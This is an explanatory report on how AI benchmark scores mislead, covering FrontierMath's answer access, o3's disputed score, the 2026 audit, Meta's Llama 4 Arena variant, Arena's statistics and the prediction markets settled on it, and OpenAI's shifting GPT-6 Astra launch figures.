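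OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept its word, it had an advantage over other developers, because a company with the answers can test many versions of a model during development and keep the one that scores best. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

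Later models provide some evidence on whether OpenAI's access to the solutions raised scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test. The model solved 52% of the 237 problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the 53 for which it did not. The standard error of this ten-point gap is about 7.6 points, so chance could easily produce it, but the comparison could also miss a real advantage of that size.

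On Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025, OpenAI's models instead did better on the problems OpenAI could not see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those and 25% of the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for the older GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 problems OpenAI could not see and 5 of the 28 it could. Memorised solutions would have raised scores on the problems OpenAI could see, so the held-out problems are probably just easier. None of these results concerns o3, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's access explains much of its models' success.

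Epoch AI promised to disclose such arrangements earlier in future. When it tested Grok 4, for example, it said that the developer, xAI, had paid for the work and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch AI had kept the right to publish any result.

### Why the released o3 scored lower

Epoch AI published its result for o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Chance cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's score of 25.2% and Epoch AI's score of about 10%. The standard error is 3.2 points for OpenAI's score on 180 problems and 1.8 points for Epoch AI's on 290, so the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference. The gap was wider for OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%.

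Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for the original test, suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, given its models more computing time per problem, or run a different subset of problems. The o3 on sale may also have been a different checkpoint from the one OpenAI tested in December.

The evidence for extra computing is the strongest, because OpenAI mentioned it at the time. A TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as attributing the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute". OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score for o3, which matched what Epoch AI later found, but the higher score made the headlines. Epoch AI's test also allowed fairly little computing. The limit was 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when Epoch AI raised it to a million because models increasingly ran into it.

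There is good evidence that the checkpoint changed too. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, and that its results might differ from those of the December version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own reasoning puzzles, found the released model significantly worse. But the foundation also said that every released version of o3 used less computing than the December one, so its results do not show how much of the drop came from the new checkpoint and how much from the reduced computing. The scores for o3-mini suggest that a large gap can arise without a change of checkpoint. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company's 32% for o3-mini came from the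 same model it sold, yet Epoch AI's score was only a third as high.

OpenAI's figures for o3-mini show how much the harness can affect a score. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a score of 20% when the model had eight tries at each problem without Python, and 32% when it had one try with Python. Without Python, the model could not have scored above 20% in one try, so Python added at least 12 points. But Epoch AI's harness also let models run Python, so access to it does not explain the gap between OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11%. The two harnesses may have differed in how they prompted the model to use Python or how long they let it work. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI's harness was internal.

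Technical faults are a less likely cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of 290 problems to them when Epoch AI first tested it, but Epoch AI mentions no such faults with o3 in its notes.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI used a 180-problem version from November 2024, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of the version it completed in February 2025. Epoch AI's 10% means that o3 solved about 29 of the 290. If the later version kept the earlier problems, o3's highest possible score on the older version would assume that all 29 were among the 180 and that o3 would also have solved the ten problems Epoch AI had since made public. That would be 39 out of 180, or 22%, which is still below OpenAI's 25.2%. On the same assumptions, o3-mini would have scored at most 23%, far below OpenAI's 32%.

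More computing power and a stronger harness probably account for most of the difference, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much each contributed. The 25.2% was a fair measure of what OpenAI could get from an early version of o3 at great expense, and the 10% was closer to what a customer could expect. Glazer's trust in the higher figure still looks reasonable.

Even an accurate score can lead people to expect too much. Glazer was so impressed by the 25% score that he expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini was nowhere near doing that, though it scored at least as well on FrontierMath when it could use Python.

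### The 2026 audit

A wrong answer in the answer key usually lowers scores, because the grading program rejects correct answers. A problem that omits an assumption can have several valid answers, only one of which earns credit. Some flaws, such as an answer that is easy to guess, raise scores.

Epoch AI's original paper reported a second review of 35 FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru. The reviewers found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. If no problem had more than one of these faults, 10 of the 35 (29%) were flawed.

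In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4. On one, the grading program had wrongly rejected answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a wording mistake, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%. It also found a wording mistake in one of its public examples, which several models had solved correctly as written.

A wider review followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any scores changed. Epoch AI released the second version on 12 June. Epoch AI gives these counts:

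| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 135 corrections and 12 removals add up to 147 of 350 problems, the 42% that Epoch AI announced. Twelve of the remaining problems are public, so the main scores are now based on 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4.

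The new version may still contain errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, the mistake won't show in its score. Human reviewers can catch such errors, but expert reviewers had already approved these problems once.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the second version but all scored higher. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, collected scores from before and after the change. On Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5% without any change to the model. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built for research mathematics, rose from 48% to 75.6%.

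The corrections explain most of GPT-5.5's rise, but perhaps not all of it. On the old version, it solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If 19 of the 48 were faulty and GPT-5.5 failed all of those, it solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%. Doing equally well on the corrected problems would have given it 59% on the new version, and solving all 12 of them would have given it 29 out of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher than that, but its standard error is about 7 points, so some of the rise may be due to luck. The two runs may also have used different settings.

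### Comparing scores across versions

The ranking stayed similar, but the gaps between models changed. The co-mathematician led GPT-5.5 by almost 13 points on the first version of Tier 4 and by only 3 on the second. The co-mathematician's first score came from a run without the computing limits that applied to other models. Comparing GPT-5.5's new score of 72.5% with the co-mathematician's old 48% would put GPT-5.5 more than 24 points ahead, although it trailed on both versions.

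FrontierMath's best-known scores are easy to misread as a single series:

| Date | Result | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six models, all below 2% | 119 in an early collection |
| December 2024 | o3, 25.2% (OpenAI's test) | 180 in the November 2024 version |
| April 2025 | o3, about 10% (Epoch AI's test) | 290 private problems from the February 2025 version |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 87% | 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the second version |

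No two rows use the same set of problems, so the table cannot show exactly how much models improved between any two dates. Still, the rise from below 2% to 87% is far too large for a change of problems to explain.

The same caution applies to comparisons with people. In a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teams of strong students and experts solved an average of 19% of 23 problems from Tiers 1–3 in four and a half hours, according to systems-analysis.ru. The contest used problems from before the audit, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. Comparing the teams' 19% with a model's 87% on the second version therefore probably exaggerates the model's lead, though correcting the teams' scores would be very unlikely to reverse it.

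Errors in a test can also look like a limit on what AI can do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so only 57% had been sound. The two percentages match partly by coincidence, since models can solve some problems that contain errors. Still, some of the problems that had seemed out of reach were probably impossible to get right.

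Old scores cannot simply be converted to the new version, because the corrections helped some models more than others. Epoch AI initially published new scores for only some notable models, according to posts copied on Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Any other model has to be tested again. Both of o3's scores probably understated its ability, but correcting the answers would not remove the difference between OpenAI's test and Epoch AI's.

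Anyone citing a FrontierMath score, or writing a forecasting question that depends on one, should therefore give the version and tier. Even "version 1" leaves some doubt, because Epoch AI changed the test settings several times while keeping most of the problems the same. When it raised the token limit in November 2025, it numbered the new setup 1.1.0 and re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. A usable citation would say that GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" effort setting, scored 72.5% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, in June 2026. It should also name the tester and link to the original result.

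### Scores in late 2026

By late 2026, the best models had solved nearly all of the corrected test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September launch post whose figures OpenAI revised after publication, lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the second version of Tier 4. It lists 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 83.0% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. With 41 private problems, Astra's score corresponds to one failure and Fable 5's to five. Epoch AI also ranked Astra first on its index of mathematics benchmarks in September.

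OpenAI's access to solutions can explain very little of a score this high. Epoch AI had held out 20 of the original Tier 4 problems and removed only seven private problems from that tier, so at least 13 held-out problems should remain. Astra can have failed at most one of them.

Epoch AI has since introduced a much harder test without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four systems resolved none. Errors in an answer key can't distort these scores, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean still could.

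## Llama 4, the Arena leaderboard and the bets settled on it

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where people compare answers from AI models and vote for the ones they prefer. It has no answer key, so its rankings reflect visitors' preferences, which may not match what is correct. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from a different version than the one Meta released. Prediction markets also use the ranking to settle bets on which company has the best AI model.

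### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how an Arena vote works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it.

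A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a score *R*, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. In an example by the blogger realcwl, a model scoring 1299 should beat one scoring 1271 in 54% of votes. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

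Visitors may prefer an answer for its length or layout. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced an optional adjustment called style control. It estimates how much voters favour longer answers and those with more headings, bold text and lists, and removes that advantage from the scores. With the adjustment on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Arena therefore has at least two defensible rankings, which can differ on which model is best.

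The scores also contain random error. Between evenly matched models, one extra point raises the probability of winning by about 0.00144. The share of wins after *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, so the score has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 6 points after 3,000. Ties make the true standard error somewhat smaller.

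### Meta's entry in April 2025

Meta's launch post listed an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one people could download. The Arena model was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and AINews reports that Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality".

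In a statement on 8 April, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

It is easy to read too much into the 32nd place. The Decoder noted that the gaps between models were often small and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Maverick was a respectable model, but much weaker than the score of 1417 implied. That score was probably accurate, but it came from a checkpoint that Meta's customers could not use.

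Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its scores. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed outsiders' trouble reproducing results to differences between cloud services. That explanation is plausible for ordinary benchmarks, since Epoch AI has found that the same open model can score differently on different hosts. It does not account for Llama 4's drop on Arena, where voters had judged two different models.

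In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ...", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun had reasons to criticise Meta, because he was leaving to launch his own startup, as The Decoder reports, and he disagreed with the company's focus on language models. His knowledge may also have been second-hand, since he described what "the team" had done. But he was a senior insider making an embarrassing statement about a company where he had worked for more than a decade, and the Arena entry was already a proven example of what he described.

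If Meta chose a different version for each benchmark, every score in its table could be accurate even though no single model could achieve them all. LeCun did not name the other benchmarks in his quoted remarks. GPQA Diamond was probably not seriously affected, because the Maverick that Epoch AI tested scored within one standard error of Meta's published result. LeCun's remarks make it harder to believe that the Arena entry was just a misunderstanding of the site's rules, but they do not justify discarding every Llama 4 result.

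### Private variants and Arena's reply

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the experimental Maverick had been one of many private entries. They had records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding, bringing Meta's total to 43. Developers saw the scores of their private variants and did not have to publish them.

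Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and the four private variants that Cohere had entered for the study. Arena also had a reputation to defend. In its point-by-point reply, it did not dispute the count of Meta's variants. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

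One disagreement was mostly about what counts as "open". Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues put the share of Arena's data at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights open. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

The share of data matters because developers can learn from the prompts. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Many prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%,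 and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

Arena replied that a language model had judged these comparisons on a fixed set of prompts, so they did not measure a gain on the live site. Arena is right, and the result should not be read as a gain in Arena points. The experiment still shows that a developer can make a model much better at Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

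Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort the ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mix, and its old battles still influence its opponents' scores. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the whole table. Arena promises a public list of retired models in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

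### The best of 27 tries

The two sides disagreed most about how far private testing can raise a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in its main text. Arena estimated 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes and said the simulation behind the larger figures used an arbitrary spread of scores.

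Suppose a developer enters 27 variants with the same true score *μ*, and each measured score has a standard error of *σ*. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2*σ* above *μ*, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%.

The chance that all 27 scores stay below *μ* + *zσ* is Φ(*z*)²⁷, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.9747, so the median best score is 1.95 standard errors above *μ*. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.00 standard errors. With 1,000 votes per variant, a developer that publishes only its best result therefore gains about 22 points on average by luck. Voters would prefer a model with a 22-point lead only 53% of the time, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move a model up several places.

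Cohere tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. Arena was right that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer could still publish the better score and move up four places, as Singh and colleagues argued.

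Arena's estimate of 11 points is close to what noise alone would produce. The best of 50 equally good variants would average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 14 points after 3,000 votes, and ties would lower that a little. The larger figures, gains of 100 points from 10 variants and 50 points from 20, imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they do not fit a single simulation. Vote noise after 1,000 votes or more is far smaller than either, so gains that large would require variants that differ in quality.

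Real variants usually differ in quality, so two standard errors usually overstates the bias. If their true scores have a standard deviation of *τ*, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(*σ*² + *τ*²), and the best of 27 scores about two of these standard deviations above the average. Only the fraction *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of this lead is luck. With *σ* = 11 and *τ* = 20, the top variant scores about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points reflect a better model and 11 are luck, which is half the bias that equal variants would produce.

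Arena argued that this is useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument holds if the developer releases that model. Meta released a different one, so its customers did not get the model voters had picked.

Maverick's high score probably came mostly from Meta's customisation rather than luck. In another Cohere experiment, nine models fitted into a gap of 38 points. If the rest of the leaderboard was about as crowded, a fall of some 30 places corresponds to more than 120 points, several times what Meta could gain by chance from picking the best of 27 variants.

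New votes dilute the luck in a variant's score. If a variant is chosen on the basis of 1,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, only a quarter of its votes carry the selection bias, and a lucky 22 points shrink to between 5 and 6. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. A developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. These rules would have caught the Llama 4 entry. But developers may still test many private variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish them all.

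The policy keeps changing. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a developer to choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a public model. The current version no longer mentions this.

### Betting on the leaderboard

A share in a prediction market pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 53 cents implies a 53% chance. Traders on Polymarket exchanged about $31.1 million on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*. A later Polymarket market, *Best AI model on August 31?*, was much smaller, at $23,063. Its two favourites were the same model at different effort settings, Claude Opus 5 at "high" (53%) and at "max" (45%), so betting on one over the other was largely betting on noise in the votes.

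A market's name is a poor guide to what settles it. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract pays if a named model leads on a given date, while its *TOPAI* contract pays if a named company leads on any day before a deadline. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* is a copy of a Polymarket question about reaching a set score during 2026.

| Market | Column used | Style control | Time of check (Eastern) | Ties | If the page is gone for good |
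|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, top model | Rank (UB) | Not stated | 10 a.m. on the date | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Kalshi decides the payouts |
| Kalshi, top company | Rank (UB) | Not stated | 10 a.m. every day | A tie does not count | Not stated; Kalshi may review the outcome |
| Polymarket, best model, August 2026 | Rank | Off | Noon on the date | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order | "Other" wins |
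| Accrue's copy, set score in 2026 | Score | Off | Any time to 11:59 p.m. on 31 December | Not needed | "No" wins |

Style control can change the winner, and Polymarket has run markets with it on and with it off. It was off for the August 2025 market in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* and on for the one in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* A casual reader would not learn this from the words "best" and "top" in the titles. Kalshi was more explicit in a later market on the first company to reach 1550 points. Its rule, given in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, removes style control.

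The hour of the check matters because Arena updates the table often. If a new model took the lead at 11 a.m., a Kalshi contract and a Polymarket contract for the same date would have different winners. Claude Fable 5.1 joined the text leaderboard on 2 September 2026, two days after the check for Polymarket's August market. If it had joined before then and taken first place, "Other" would have won, because Polymarket added no models to that market after it opened.

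Alphabetical tie-breaks give some companies a small advantage. If two equally good models have scores rounded to whole numbers and the gap between them has a standard error of 7 points, they will show the same score about 6% of the time. Under the 2025 rules, Google would then beat xAI because its name comes first alphabetically. Using unrounded scores, as the August 2026 market did, makes ties very unlikely.

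Arena has also changed how it handles ties. Under Kalshi's "Rank (UB)", a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. If model A scores 1500 and model B scores 1497, each give or take 6 points, their intervals overlap and both rank first. Arena later replaced this column with a raw rank, which has no ties and puts A first and B second, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with the intervals.

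Traders can win or lose money on that change alone. A Polymarket question on whether Mistral will lead by the end of 2026 pays out even if its model ties for first, according to Polymarket Explorer, a site that copies the platform's rules. Kalshi's company contract pays nothing on a tie. If B were Mistral's model, a bet on Mistral would win on Polymarket before the change but lose after it, and A's maker would qualify on Kalshi only after the change. A trader could still argue that "Rank (UB)" now means the better end of the rank spread, in which case A and B remain tied.

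Most of the Polymarket rules handle a temporary outage by waiting until the page returns, but they differ on a permanent one. The June 2026 market in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* would have used another, unnamed source. The August market would have resolved to "Other", which was trading at about 1%, so anyone who bought "Other" was also betting that Arena would shut down. In Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*, a score still missing seven days after the model's release counts as "No".

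Copies of a market's rules are not always reliable. Accrue and Polymarket Explorer each have a page titled *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, but the tie-break rules differ. Accrue's version goes straight from a tied score to alphabetical order, while Polymarket Explorer's has another step first. A trader should read the rules on the platform that will pay out.

### When the votes behind the score change

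What a benchmark measures can change while its page stays online, as happened when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's math problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several such changes in 2026. On 12 May Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles, and over the following month it added similar votes going back to March. It warned that scores would shift slightly. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, and Arena added corrections for both biases.

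On 12 July Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its other leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, probably because the model had returned from its withdrawal with an additional filter.

Arena made a bigger change on 30 July, when, according to its *Product Changelog*, it launched AutoEval. This system scores a model within an hour of its release by replacing human voters with a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena reports that AutoEval picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they are over 10 points apart. That is accurate enough for choosing which models to try, but too coarse to settle a bet on whether a score is 1549 or 1550. The August market excluded AutoEval scores, but the rule for the set-score question does not mention them.

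Private testing is also a problem for traders, because a developer can learn an unreleased model's score before anyone else. Kalshi bars employees of the source agency and anyone with important non-public information about the leaderboard from trading in its 1550 market. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce.

### Disputes over settlement

The best-documented settlement disputes are not about AI, but Arena questions could fail in the same ways. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome, and others can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events at about $972 million. That figure covers all trading in those events, so the amount wrongly paid out must be much smaller.

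The voters often have money at stake. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 outcomes that UMA holders had settled and found that in 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market. All of those voters sided with their own bets. This contradicts Polymarket's description of UMA holders as "an impartial arbiter", but it does not prove that they voted dishonestly, since people who sincerely believe an answer will tend to both bet on it and vote for it.

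In one dispute, the event happened before the market's deadline but the evidence appeared after it. The market asked whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant (2026) reported that the company sold 32 between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Two proposals to settle the market as "No" were challenged, and the question went to a vote. "Yes" was trading at 12 cents at the time. The same problem could arise if votes cast on 31 December lifted a model over a threshold but Arena didn't update its table until 1 January.

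In another dispute, over a market on a NASCAR race, UMA's process rejected a proposal for being too early even though it named the correct result, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. A rule that names a results page should therefore also specify when the page's contents become final. Kalshi's two contracts do this by ignoring any revision made after they expire.

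### A question that a missing page cannot decide

The set-score question is the weakest of those in the table. If Arena closed in December, "No" would win even if a model had been about to pass the threshold. The question also pays if any model reaches the score on any day. This is the best-of-many problem again, since dozens of models with noisy, frequently updated scores have many chances to cross the line by luck. With a threshold of 1550, a safer version would be:

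> At noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, will any publicly available model have a score of at least 1550 in Arena's overall text table with style control off? Scores labelled "AutoEval" or "preliminary" do not count. The question's author will save a public snapshot of the table at noon every day while the question is open. The 31 December snapshot settles the question. If it is missing or unreadable, the latest readable one from the previous seven days settles it. If there is none, the platform cancels the question and returns all stakes. If Arena changes how it calculates scores, the threshold moves by the median change among models listed both immediately before and after. Revisions published after the deciding snapshot do not count.

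The adjustable threshold works because only differences between Arena scores are meaningful. If a new method raised the median model's score by 12 points overnight, the threshold would rise to 1562. The adjustment corrects for a shift in all the scores but not for a change that spreads them further apart.

Arena's public dataset can lag behind the website, which limits its use as a simpler fallback. In *Text style control is out of sync* (andreferretti), a user pointed out that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the dataset, and a member of Arena's staff had to update the dataset by hand.

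The new wording prevents anyone from winning the bet merely because a website has closed, but it has two drawbacks. A model that passed 1550 in October and fell back by December would no longer count, and a forecaster who was right gets nothing if the question is cancelled.

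## GPT-6 Astra: a launch post whose numbers kept changing

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a blog post comparing its scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and of rival models. Over the next two days, the company changed at least eight of those scores and then changed most of them back, without noting the changes on the page. The post also compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar games, with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, which several news reports did not mention.

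### Two days of edits

OpenAI planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern Time and did so shortly afterwards. It then took the post down and put it back later that afternoon. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage. Finally, it said it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) compares copies of the post saved by an internet archive. The archive saved the first copy at 2:23 p.m. and the fifth at 3:11 p.m. Several scores were different in the sixth, saved shortly after 5:15 p.m. The copies do not show exactly when OpenAI made the edits. The last column below comes from OpenAI's post as it stood on 5 September.

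| Score (%) | First value | Later value | When Fortune reported, 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
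| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6 (draft sent to the press) | 99.9 | 99.99 | 99.9 |

The 99.99% is probably a slip in Fortune's article, since copies of the post from 3 and 5 September both have 99.9%.

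Most of the changes made on the evening of 3 September made Astra look better. Its reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes false claims, halved, and its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6. Other edits made Astra look worse by comparison. OpenAI's Sol was given a higher score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, which made Sol look better but reduced the improvement over it shown by Astra, which scored 39.0%. Two Anthropic models also gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test.

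By 5 September, OpenAI had restored five of the eight scores it had changed after publication. The three lasting changes were 0.2 points for Astra and 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models, and together they slightly favoured Anthropic. This does not fit a plan to inflate Astra's results, although OpenAI may have reversed some edits because a reporter was asking about them.

The FrontierMath values look like real test results rather than typing errors, because every value in the table corresponds to a whole number of Tier 4's 41 private problems, each worth about 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's published score went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36. OpenAI may have been switching between test runs or effort settings.

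On 10 September, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's post listed the older Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% (37 problems). The English post had listed it at 87.8% (36 problems) five days earlier. The translators may have worked from a different draft. Epoch AI's own test supports the English figure. It had given the model 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

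### Explanations for the edits

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the post would give its "best estimate of available model performance". Noise easily explains Astra's 0.2-point difference on Terminal-Bench, but it is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5.1's temporary loss of almost ten points. OpenAI also gave Astra's hallucination rate as 2% on Thursday evening and had changed that figure by Friday.

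The change in the hallucination rate could be noise, depending on how many questions the test has, which OpenAI did not disclose. If two runs on 120 questions each gave rates of 4.2% and 2%, the gap would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. On 5,000 questions, the same gap would be more than six standard errors and would need another explanation. Sol's rate fell by 2.8 points at the same time, so a change to the test or its grading is at least as likely as chance.

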